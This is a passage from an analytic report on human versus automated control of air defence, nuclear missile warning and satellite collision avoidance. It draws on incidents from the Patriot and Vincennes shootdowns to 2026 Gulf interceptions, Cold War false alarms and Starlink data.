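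The Army knew about some of this beforehand. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), tests in the region had shown "too many points of failure" in identification. Hawley had written a paper in 1992 warning against reliance on automatic mode, and a member of the later investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. He does not blame the crews, who did what the Army had trained them to do. After 1991 the Army had cut training time and put less experienced people at the consoles, and their training stressed drills over judgement.

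*Machine Failing* (2024) attributes both the Patriot shootings and the loss of the Iranian airliner in 1988 to the way armed forces buy and develop software. It also covers the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software. Either poor training or poor design could explain the F/A-18 case, because the director did not know what "ready" meant in automatic mode and the system let an order to prepare also act as an order to fire.

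Tighter human control also carried risks. The Army briefing recommended operating Patriot manually. After the second shooting, the Air Force, which controls Patriot's operations, went further and barred crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew could get permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. The restriction did no harm because Iraq fired no more missiles that needed intercepting, but a few more launches could have made it look like a serious mistake.

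### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes misread largely correct data and fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The Vincennes was one of the first ships with the Aegis combat system. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) could reconstruct the event second by second because the ship's computers had recorded what the sensors detected and which buttons the operators pressed.

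The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, while the Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats. An operator queried the airliner's IFF but left the device set to the area around the airfield. He received a military code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and announced that the plane was an F-14. The code never appeared again, and the ship's main radar system recorded only a kind of code that civilian aircraft use. One officer suggested that the plane might be an airliner, but nobody else in the control room questioned the F-14 label.

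The crew called the aircraft repeatedly and got no answer. Captain Will Rogers had permission to fire if it came within 20 miles, and his air-warfare officer asked to fire. Rogers waited, because the ship had detected none of the radar signals he would have expected from an attacking fighter. Then a crewman began to report that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and gaining speed, although it was climbing and his own screen would have shown that. The air-warfare officer could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but he passed the report to Rogers, who gave the order to fire when the aircraft was about 10 miles away.

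The decision came seven minutes and five seconds after first detection. Rogers learned of the possible threat about four minutes before he fired, and he spent most of that time on the boats and a jammed gun. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

Two medical officers suggested that the crewman had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure that a fighter is attacking may unconsciously reject data that do not fit. The software's altitude reading was right and he reported the opposite, so this was not automation bias. But once someone had entered the F-14 label into the system, it looked like established fact and the crew trusted it. The design also made checking harder, because the four large screens that the captain and his senior officers watched could not show altitude in real time.

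Sources disagree about whether Aegis identified the aircraft correctly. Kahn and colleagues write that it identified the aircraft as civilian, and people sometimes say that the crew ignored a machine that was right. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the Department of Defense's investigation that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The endorsement is closer to the event and more specific. If Crowe is right, Aegis had the correct altitude, but people had to identify the aircraft.

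It is also unclear how much the altitude error mattered. Crist thought the last false report "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because during a battle an unidentified aircraft was heading for his ship and not answering. Crowe was defending a Navy captain at a time of international outrage, but his argument was reasonable, because a climbing aircraft nine miles away could still have attacked.

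Whether Aegis would have spared the airliner in its automatic setting depends on the rules someone would have written beforehand. If the rules had allowed it to fire only at descending aircraft, the system would have held fire, because its altitude data correctly showed the airliner climbing. Under a rule to shoot at any unidentified aircraft that closed on the ship and ignored warnings, it would have fired, possibly sooner than Rogers did.

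The attack on the Stark a year earlier had affected those choices. Afterwards the Navy revised its rules of engagement to stress that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. In the terms of the firing rule, the attack drew attention to M, the harm of holding fire, before the Vincennes showed how great F, the harm of firing by mistake, could be, and people were making the decisions on both ships.

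### Interceptions in the Iran war of 2026

In the war that began with US and Israeli strikes on Iran at the end of February 2026, air defences faced far more targets than Patriot did in 2003. Reuters (2026) collected the figures that Gulf defence ministries had published by 3 March. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) reported intercepting 172 of 186 ballistic missiles (92%), and Qatar reported intercepting 98 of 101. Kuwait said it intercepted all 178 it tracked. The UAE also reported intercepting 93% of drones, but Qatar reported stopping only 24 of 39.

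These are very good results if they are right, but nobody outside the governments has checked them. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* reports that the figures probably include interceptions by US forces, though this is unclear. It puts the rates reported by some Gulf states at 80 to 90%, similar to Ukraine's best. The rates also depend on how ministries count. Thirteen of the missiles that the UAE did not intercept fell into the sea. If the defenders saw where those missiles were heading and let them go, the UAE stopped 172 of the 173 it needed to stop. If the defenders fired at them and missed, 92% is the fairer figure. Bahrain reported only the 73 missiles and 91 drones it destroyed, so its rate cannot be calculated.

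These figures are good evidence that computers, radars and interceptors can together stop most of a large attack. They do not show whether removing human approval improved the result, because they do not include the systems' operating modes and nobody has published how many of the shots a person authorised. The drone figures are even weaker evidence about automatic batteries because, according to CSIS, Gulf states generally used helicopters, aircraft and short-range weapons against drones and kept Patriot for missiles.

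### Friendly fire in the same war

On the morning of 2 March, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during an Iranian attack. All six aircrew ejected and survived. CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, stated in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot the jets down by mistake. This wording suggested that a Patriot system had again shot down friendly aircraft.

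Three people familiar with initial reports soon gave the Wall Street Journal a different account, in which one Kuwaiti fighter had fired three missiles (cited in Rogoway, 2026). Rogoway, editor of the defence news site TWZ, could not confirm this, but thought that the damage to one aircraft and the crews' survival fitted small air-to-air missiles better than large ground-based ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* gave a similar account from its own sources. CENTCOM would not comment during its investigation, and no final findings appear to be public.

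If those accounts are right, a human pilot decided to fire each time and made the same mistake three times. The pilot may have relied on a faulty identification from a radar or a controller, so automation could have played a part, but nothing published establishes that. The case weakens the assumption that a person who has to fire the weapon will recognise a friendly aircraft, but it should not count as evidence against automatic batteries.

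A second incident does involve Patriot. On 9 March an explosion over a neighbourhood in Bahrain injured 32 people and damaged about 60 homes. The US military blamed an Iranian drone. Twelve days later Bahrain's government acknowledged that a Patriot had been involved and said that it had intercepted a drone (Landay, Pell and El Dahan, 2026). In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair concluded from videos, satellite images and the pattern of damage, with moderate to high confidence, that the interceptor came from a US-operated battery and that its own explosion caused most of the harm.

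Lewis and colleagues find it most plausible that the battery fired two interceptors at one target and the second malfunctioned. They also consider that the interceptor might have hit a real drone at low altitude, though nobody has produced drone debris, or that the battery might have fired it at a false radar return, as in 2003. The operating mode is unknown. By their analysis, the interceptor exploded 11 or 12 seconds after launch. A supervisor would have had to notice the fault and abort within that time, and before the interceptor was over the houses. The incident also suggests that a mistaken interception over a city can do more harm than wasting an interceptor, because the warhead can come down where people live.

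In the most recent case, on 4 December 2026, the pilot of a US F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) quotes CENTCOM's preliminary finding that another US aircraft had targeted the F-16 by mistake. It is unclear whether a weapon hit the jet. Slayton also notes that the US Navy shot down one of its own F/A-18s over the Red Sea in December 2024 while trying to intercept missiles from Yemen. Friendly fire can happen without an automatic weapon, but these cases cannot show whether people or machines cause more of it, because there is no count of how often each had the chance.

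### Experiments on people who take advice from machines

Unlike combat records, experiments let researchers give similar people different advice and compare what they do. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with the help of a decision aid. They told some participants that the aid was an AI and others that it was a human analyst.

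People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty and people's confidence in their own ability also had an effect. The middle group is the worrying one for armed forces, because a short course that makes operators comfortable with a system could leave them more prone to automation bias than before.

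Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested a more extreme case in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission saw images briefly, judged whether each showed an enemy or civilians, and then heard a robot's assessment. Although the robot disagreed at random, participants reversed their judgement in most of the cases where it did, and their accuracy fell substantially. It was reasonable for them to listen, since they were unsure of what they had seen and had no reason to expect worthless advice. An officer using new software to judge an ambiguous radar track is in the same position.

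Neither study used Patriot or Aegis crews, and nobody's life depended on the answers. Trained operators might do better because they know how the system behaves, or worse because they are tired and have seen it be right hundreds of times. Supervising an automatic battery also mostly means waiting. A US general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory in 2004 as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The experiments, by contrast, tested single judgements made with full attention.

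Car crashes provide some evidence on how people supervise an automatic system while waiting to step in. Kahn and colleagues describe a US safety regulator's examination of nearly 1,000 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance software, which steers while the driver is supposed to watch the road. The regulator found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver had apparently played a part, and judged that the design did not keep drivers engaged enough. In an early fatal case, the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts. Tesla drivers need no special training, so these crashes probably overstate how badly soldiers would do. Another finding may apply better to soldiers. Drivers who start with a capable system tend to carry their trust over to others that may be less capable. Patriot crews did something similar when they extended the trust the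 system had earned against Scud missiles to airspace full of friendly aircraft.

### When a supervisor helps

A supervisor who blocks mistaken shots will also block some correct ones, by refusing them or by taking too long. Suppose that an automatic defence would take w wrong shots and r right ones. The supervisor blocks a share a of the wrong shots and a share b of the right ones. With F as the harm of a wrong shot and M as the harm of failing to take a right one, supervision does more good than harm if

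a × w × F > b × r × M.

In 2003 there were two wrong shots and nine right ones. If F and M are assumed equal for simplicity, a supervisor who stops half the wrong shots is worth having as long as they lose fewer than one in nine of the right ones. In an attack with 900 missiles and the same two mistakes, they would have to lose fewer than one in 900. No crew under such pressure is likely to be that accurate. This supports the adjustable control planned for Golden Dome. Hawley, though critical of Patriot, also accepts near-autonomous operation against large salvos. He warns that operators who distrust the automation too much can also cause a defence to fail.

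The value of a depends on much more than whether a person is supervising, including how much time that person has. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and Captain Rogers had slightly less. That was enough time to refuse to fire but apparently not enough to work out from scratch what was happening. Waiting would have helped the Patriot crew, if the British summary is right that the label would have changed. Rogers did wait while the airliner flew about ten miles, but the additional reports he collected came from people who had already made up their minds.

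Both crews lacked a piece of evidence that did not depend on the first mistake. For the Tornado, that could have been a track from another radar with a record of where the aircraft had come from. On the Vincennes, it was a number on a nearby screen. An operator can check one such item within a minute if the display puts it in front of them and training has made checking it a habit. Without such evidence, more time may only make people more confident.

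Hawley thinks that training has to include hard cases in which the system is wrong, so that operators learn when to doubt it. By his account, the Army has added such cases since 2003 and now accepts that Patriot can be wrong, but it still moves people out of the job before they become proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. An automatic system with a badly trained crew is, in his words, "a de facto fully automated system", regardless of the rules on human control. He now doubts that even well-trained people can reliably supervise complex automation, because they must stay alert for hours and then understand a situation immediately. This is one expert's judgement, based mainly on one weapon, but the experiments give some reason to take it seriously.

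Nobody has measured a or b in combat. A wrong shot leaves wreckage and leads to an inquiry, but when an operator correctly refuses to fire on a friendly aircraft, often nobody records it. The evidence of near misses with Patriot's automatic mode in 1991 is only anecdotal. Commanders also choose the mode to suit the threat, so comparing automatic with semi-automatic shots would largely mean comparing shots at ballistic missiles with shots at aircraft.

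Armed forces could get closer to an answer by keeping recordings like those the Vincennes kept. They could replay a real raid in a simulator to several crews, and to the automatic mode alone, and count how many friendly aircraft each would have shot down and how many missiles each would have let through. The Gulf states and the United States could now try this with their radar data from hundreds of Iranian missiles, which flew while many friendly aircraft were in the air.

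## The history of false missile warnings

Officers who watch for a nuclear attack do much the same job as a Patriot crew, but they have had many false alarms and never a real attack. Declassified memos and official inquiries describe some of these alarms almost minute by minute, and are the best evidence of how people act when a computer reports incoming nuclear missiles.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes pairing heat-sensing satellites with radars as an important cross-check in the US warning system, because one event is unlikely to fool both. In 1980, computers at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts. Two belonged to the Pentagon and one to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear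 bombers and land-based missiles. These posts also received some sensor data directly.

When something looked suspicious, duty officers at the four posts held a conference call. If they could not dismiss the threat, they moved to a "threat assessment conference" with more senior officers. The last step was a "missile attack conference" with the president. According to Hart and Goldwater, from January 1979 to June 1980 officers held 147 calls about possible threats to North America, or about one every four days, as well as 3,703 routine ones. They held four threat assessment conferences in that period, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

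### NORAD's test data, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at all four command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a history based on declassified documents, reports that software simulating a Soviet attack was running as a test of NORAD's computers, and its output somehow crossed into the live warning display. This corrects the many accounts that blame a technician for loading a training tape by mistake. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person or a computer had caused it.

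The false attack was convincing because programmers had written it to resemble a real one. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes it as an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles. But the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing, as Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained to President Jimmy Carter in a memo attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). Officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who could see data straight from the sensors, noticed within 60 seconds that it contradicted the warning. A threat assessment conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

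In those minutes NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Wright adds that bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews went on heightened alert. Brown, however, told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the records, but he also had reason to reassure the president.

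NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but had not received the money. After the alarm it got a $16 million test site, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors. The site came too late to prevent two repeats. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data again entered the system as real on 5 and 6 March 1980, once because an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. Officers recognised both errors at once because they knew tests were under way.

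### NORAD's faulty chip, 1980

The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at about 2:25 a.m. Washington time. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russia's nuclear forces, pieced together the sequence of events from several official accounts.

| Minutes from the start | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later 200 |
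| 2 | SAC sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 15 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 24 | The duty officer moves to a threat assessment conference |
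| 26 | An airborne command post takes off in the Pacific |
| 32 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later |

The cause was a faulty chip worth 46 cents. To test its communication lines, NORAD continuously sent the other command posts messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so they showed no missiles, and its staff could not see what the other posts were seeing.

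According to Hart and Goldwater, officers had three reasons to disbelieve the screens: the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and screens at different posts showed different attacks. At one point a display indicated that 220 missiles had already landed. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that the right people had recognised the error within two or three minutes.

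It still took them half an hour to end the alert. Hart and Goldwater accept the explanation that the duty officer called the threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this far too generous. He thinks the officers were following checklists, and no checklist gave them the option of saying that the machine could not be trusted. On 6 June, NORAD ran the same equipment to find the fault, and the false attack appeared again. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines and kept them on alert for 17 minutes. NORAD had by then installed a program to catch a repeat of the error, but the program missed it, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

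Hart and Goldwater defend SAC's reaction. Bombers have only a few minutes to escape an attack, and crews can switch the engines off, so the firing rule justifies starting them even when an attack is unlikely. But the harm also depends on how a rival reacts. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that such an error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When reporters asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might respond to a US alert with one of their own, a US defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

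The duty officers' doubts may also have been slow to reach the president's advisers. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote in a memoir that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was called at three in the morning about 250 Soviet missiles, and then called again and told there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from telephoning Carter when he learned from a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 history dates the story to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) to 3 June 1980. The later date fits better, because the June alarm came at that hour and the screens showed 200 missiles and then 2,020. If that date is right, Brzezinski was still preparing for nuclear war some minutes after officers at the command posts had stopped believing the warning.

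### The Soviet satellite alarm, 1983

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a secret centre near Moscow that received data from Soviet warning satellites. One satellite signalled a launch from a US missile base in Montana, then four more. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) explains that the alerts went automatically to the General Staff, but that Petrov had about ten minutes to judge whether they were real. He reported a malfunction after about five minutes, according to WGBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017).

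The satellite had registered sunlight reflected from cloud tops as a missile's exhaust. RFE/RL reports that a program meant to filter out such reflections failed. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* summarises the reasons Petrov later gave for his decision. He expected a real US attack to involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the satellites. Ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing. At other times he spoke of a gut feeling.

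Petrov had reason to distrust the warning system. He spent most of his working time improving its software, and the Soviet Union had put it into service in late 1982 before it was ready. An officer who knew the system only as a user might well have believed the warning, especially since a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner a few weeks earlier.

### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket that a US-Norwegian team had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. It was bigger than the rockets that usually flew from there. Its altitude and range resembled those of a Trident II, a US submarine-launched missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, but the notice never reached the warning crew.

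In this case one missile was enough to cause alarm because Russian planners feared that an attack might begin with a single nuclear explosion at high altitude to blind their radars. The operators kept tracking the rocket until they could see that it was heading away from Russia, towards Spitsbergen. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects accounts of how long this took, which range from "a matter of minutes" to about half an hour.

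Experts in the same collection disagree widely about the danger. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age because, he said, President Boris Yeltsin had opened his nuclear briefcase in earnest. Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for him the next day. He rates the incident at three out of ten. His view rests partly on private conversations, but he also argues that the Russian system was not built to launch in response to one missile and that the standard procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian soil. If so, Petrov's false alarm was also less likely to lead to a nuclear launch than most accounts suggest.

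### How often an alarm would be real

Real attacks are so rare that even a good warning system would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. The system detects 99.9% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. The chance that an alarm is real is then

(0.00001 × 0.999) / (0.00001 × 0.999 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.01, or 1%.

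The table shows what happens over ten million days if engineers reduce the false alarms and change nothing else.

| False alarm on | False alarms | Attacks detected | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 day in 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 day in 10 million | 1 | 100 | 99% |

Even after a hundredfold improvement, which would be very hard to engineer, an alarm would be no more likely to be real than false. The system in use in 1979 and 1980 performed worse than the one in the first row of the table. It led to four threat assessment conferences in 18 months, or one every 137 days. On the same assumptions, about 0.1% of such alarms would have been real.

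Adding a second sensor helps more than improving the first a hundredfold. If two sensors each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will give one on the same day only once in a million days. An alarm from both would be real about 91% of the time. But independence is hard to achieve, because two satellites that run the same software can make the same mistake. A display that merges all the sensors can also fail even when every sensor is right, as NORAD's did.

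The result depends just as much on the chance of an attack that day. In a severe crisis, someone might put that chance at 1 in 100. Alarms from the original system, which gives a false one every 1,000 days, would then also be right 91% of the time. A false warning is therefore most believable in a crisis, when it is also most dangerous. Wright thinks low tension helped officers to doubt the 1979 alarm. The chance that a rival will attack on a given day is a political judgement that no sensor can measure.

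### What better AI could add

In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for AI that identifies space and missile threats. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that existing tools struggle to distinguish objects that fly close together and to keep up with new threats. The new software would combine radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence, and would issue alerts with a confidence score within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. The alerts could go to an analyst in the loop, to a person on the loop or straight into "automated workflows". The request concerns missile defence and space operations, not nuclear retaliation, but a leader considering retaliation would rely on similar data.

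The sensors are also improving. In July 2026 the Space Development Agency awarded about $1.75 billion for 36 more missile-tracking satellites (U.S. Space Force, 2026). Several satellites watching the same place from different angles would make an error like the one in 1983 less likely, because sunlight glinting off a cloud towards one satellite usually misses the others.

Software that combined all these sources could have helped in each of the four cases. In 1979 and 1980 it could have compared the display with the direct sensor data and flagged the contradiction within seconds. A classifier trained on many images of sunlit cloud might have caught the reflections that the Soviet filter missed. In 1995 a program could have matched the radar track with Norway's notice, if somebody had entered it. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites the argument that more accurate and timely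 warning would give leaders more time to consider a response.

Some of these improvements need no AI. A fixed rule is enough to compare two displays, and after June 1980 SAC told its duty officer to compare them himself under most conditions before alerting the bombers. Machine learning is more useful for recognising the varied patterns of clouds and sunlight. Engineers also have plenty of examples of these patterns, because the warning system detects harmless events every day.

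No country with a warning system has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so AI models have no real examples to learn from. Satellites have observed many test launches, so a classifier can learn to recognise a missile's exhaust, but it cannot learn from experience how a nuclear war begins. Developers would have to train it on simulated attacks, and the 1979 alarm was itself a simulated attack. A model trained on such exercises, and given only the data that reached NORAD's display, would probably have classified the attack as real with high confidence.

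The confidence score itself could mislead officers. Suppose developers test the illustrative system on equal numbers of simulated attacks and ordinary days. It detects 99.9% of the attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the ordinary days, so 99.9% of its alarms in the test are correct. In service, where attacks are very rare, the same error rates would mean that only 1% of its alarms were correct. An officer who sees "99.9%" on a screen needs to know what that figure measures. A safer design would report how much more likely the data are under an attack than without one, and leave people to estimate the chance of an attack.

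Events outside the training data are a further weakness. The 1995 rocket was new to the operators, and it would have been new to a model trained on their records. An enemy could also create unfamiliar data on purpose. Hart and Goldwater worried in 1980 that an attacker might feed stray signals into the system first, so that officers would still be looking for the fault when the real missiles arrived. An attacker facing an AI filter might try to make a real launch resemble something the filter was trained to ignore. Making the filter more sensitive would not remove this problem, because a filter sensitive enough to miss no launch would also raise many false alarms.

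Podvig notes that in June 1980 officers gave weight to a display of random numbers even though their sensors showed nothing, and asks what they would have done with a situation assessment from a sophisticated AI. A call to NORAD might not have helped if nobody there knew how the software had reached its conclusion. In 1980 officers could also tell that the machine was broken, because it showed missiles that had already landed and totals that jumped from 2 to 200. Software that combines conflicting inputs into one coherent picture could hide such clues and so strengthen automation bias.

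A country whose weapons would survive a first strike can wait before responding to an alarm, so AI looks more useful to it for casting doubt on the alarm than for confirming it. The United States is in that position. Wright counted more than 1,000 US submarine warheads in 2015 and expected many hundreds to survive a Russian first strike. Duty officers would still need to see the raw sensor data, because officers caught the errors of 1979 and 1980 by checking it.

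### The argument from Petrov

Those who want people to keep control of nuclear weapons often cite Petrov. In 1983 the satellite warning system reported an attack, Petrov doubted it, and no war followed. He drew on his idea of how a war would start and on his knowledge of the system's flaws. The software could not do the same, because neither was in the satellite's data.

But the known cases are a biased sample. If an officer had believed a false alarm and a full nuclear exchange had followed, few people would be left to write about it. Historians would therefore see a record of successful human judgement even if that judgement were poor on average. A smaller exchange would have left many witnesses, so the fact that none has happened is some evidence that the safeguards work, but the evidence is weak because there are so few serious cases. Four correct decisions out of four are compatible,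 at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 53%.

The record also shows only how officers respond to false alarms, because every alarm so far has been false. An officer who dismissed them all without looking would have been right every time, and nobody knows how often a careful officer would also dismiss a real attack. Petrov's main reason for dismissing his alarm was that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. That reasoning would have been a poor guide to the attack Russian planners feared in 1995, which began with one. In 1980, Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real one to be ignored.

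Supporters of automation can add that Petrov had to intervene only because a program had failed. A better classifier might have recognised the sunlight and raised no alarm, which would have been safer than relying on whoever was on shift. This is a good argument for better warning software, but not for letting software order a launch. For that, engineers would have to know that the classifier had no similar flaws, and the Soviet engineers did not know about this one until the alarm. In the United States too, false events continued after the repairs of 1980, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, which summarises testimony given to Congress in 1985.

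Whether people voice doubts about a warning also depends on how their organisation treats those who do. Soviet investigators tried to blame human error instead of admitting flaws in the hardware, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000). Petrov's superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him over his paperwork and reassigned him. An officer who saw this might have found it safer to pass the next alarm up the chain of command.

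## Operating experience with automation in orbit

Missile-warning satellites send what they detect to people on the ground, who decide what to do. On thousands of other satellites, software already decides when to fire the thrusters, without anyone approving it first. This is by far the largest body of experience with automation in space, though nearly all of it comes from civilian satellites in peacetime.

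Objects on crossing orbits approach each other at about 10 kilometres a second, so one that is 600 kilometres away arrives in about a minute. Radio signals reach low orbit in a few thousandths of a second, so the delay is rarely a problem. Gaps in contact matter more, because a satellite in low orbit stays above a given ground station's horizon for only a few minutes at a time. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) add in *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation* that no central computer could coordinate every movement of a large constellation, because the calculation is too big.

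Trackers also have more satellites to watch. In CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), a discussion among four specialists, Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation says there are more than 15,000 active satellites. She recalls when there were only about 1,000 and trackers could mostly ignore their manoeuvres. She also mentions arguments that the US Space Force needs to double in size.

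### Automatic collision avoidance

Most of the public data concerns Starlink, the internet constellation run by SpaceX. In a report to the US communications regulator, SpaceX (2026) counted 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, or one every 76 seconds. A US military squadron compares predicted orbits and issues warnings of close approaches. A Starlink satellite moves if the chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, whereas the usual industry threshold is 1 in 10,000.

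In terms of the firing rule, SpaceX acts as if a collision were more than three million times as harmful as a needless manoeuvre. That is reasonable, because a needless manoeuvre uses a little fuel and interrupts some service, while a collision can scatter debris across orbits that everyone uses. Nobody minds that nearly all the resulting manoeuvres are false alarms.

The number of Starlink collision-avoidance manoeuvres is rising, but it is a poor measure of danger. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (2026) gives 148,696 manoeuvres for the previous six months. SpaceX has over time lowered the collision risk at which its satellites manoeuvre, which raises the count even if nothing else changes. In *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, de Selding made this point about an earlier increase.

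Eight people on duty around the clock could spend ten minutes on each manoeuvre, so the number of manoeuvres alone does not rule out human approval. But the reviewers would have only the predictions that the software already uses, and they would be preventing mistakes that do almost no harm.

In the same six months, the system failed 22 times to reduce a risk as far as intended, or about once for every 9,400 manoeuvres. The table groups the causes SpaceX gives.

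| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking of the other object | 12 |
| Newly launched satellites without adequate tracking or predictions | 5 |
| Outage of the website that delivers the warnings | 3 |
| Missing or inaccurate data from the other satellite's operator | 2 |

SpaceX is describing its own system, and few other operators publish comparable figures. SpaceX says the software never made a bad decision when it had good data. Three of the failures involved satellites from one Chinese launch in December 2025. According to *Spacecraft from Chinese launch nearly slammed into Starlink satellite, SpaceX says*, one of these satellites passed within 200 metres of a Starlink satellite, and SpaceX knew of no attempt to coordinate beforehand.

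Operators can no longer safely switch this automation off. Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025), in *An Orbital House of Cards*, calculated how long it would take, on average, for a possible collision to occur in low orbit if every satellite stopped manoeuvring. For January 2018 the answer was 164 days, and for June 2025 it was 5.5 days. With an average wait of τ days, the chance of at least one possible collision within t days is

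P = 1 − e^(−t/τ).

In one day without manoeuvres, the chance that two satellites would pass within 10 metres of each other was about 0.6% in 2018 and 17% in 2025. The calculation counts such a pass as a possible collision, though some of the satellites would miss.

### Tracking and unusual behaviour

The standard public tracking data give each object's orbit at one moment, on the assumption that it will not manoeuvre. Clayton Swope of CSIS compares this to tracking an airliner by assuming it will fly straight for the next 45 minutes. The head of US Space Command, General Stephen Whiting, wants faster machine-to-machine links and tracks good enough to aim a weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

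Machine learning could help by modelling how each satellite normally moves and flagging departures. Satellite movements have patterns it could learn. In work described by CSIS, Madeleine Chang examined ten years of movements by Chinese satellites in the geostationary belt, about 36,000 kilometres up, and found that 85% stayed where they were. Some of the others stopped beside one satellite after another, and some drifted along the belt without stopping. Tools for operators are at an early stage. The Aerospace Corporation has built a proof of concept on Google's AI platform to help people manage large constellations. There is little public evidence of how often such tools mistake a harmless movement for a threat.

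Processing data on board saves time, because the satellite can send a conclusion instead of raw measurements. Airforce Technology's *Sensor to shooter* (2026) describes data centres in orbit as part of Golden Dome, but there is little public evidence about how they would perform. A computer in orbit may still depend on the ground for information about everything outside the satellite. Starlink's avoidance software already runs on the satellites, but it missed three manoeuvres when a website on the ground went down.

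### Weapons in orbit

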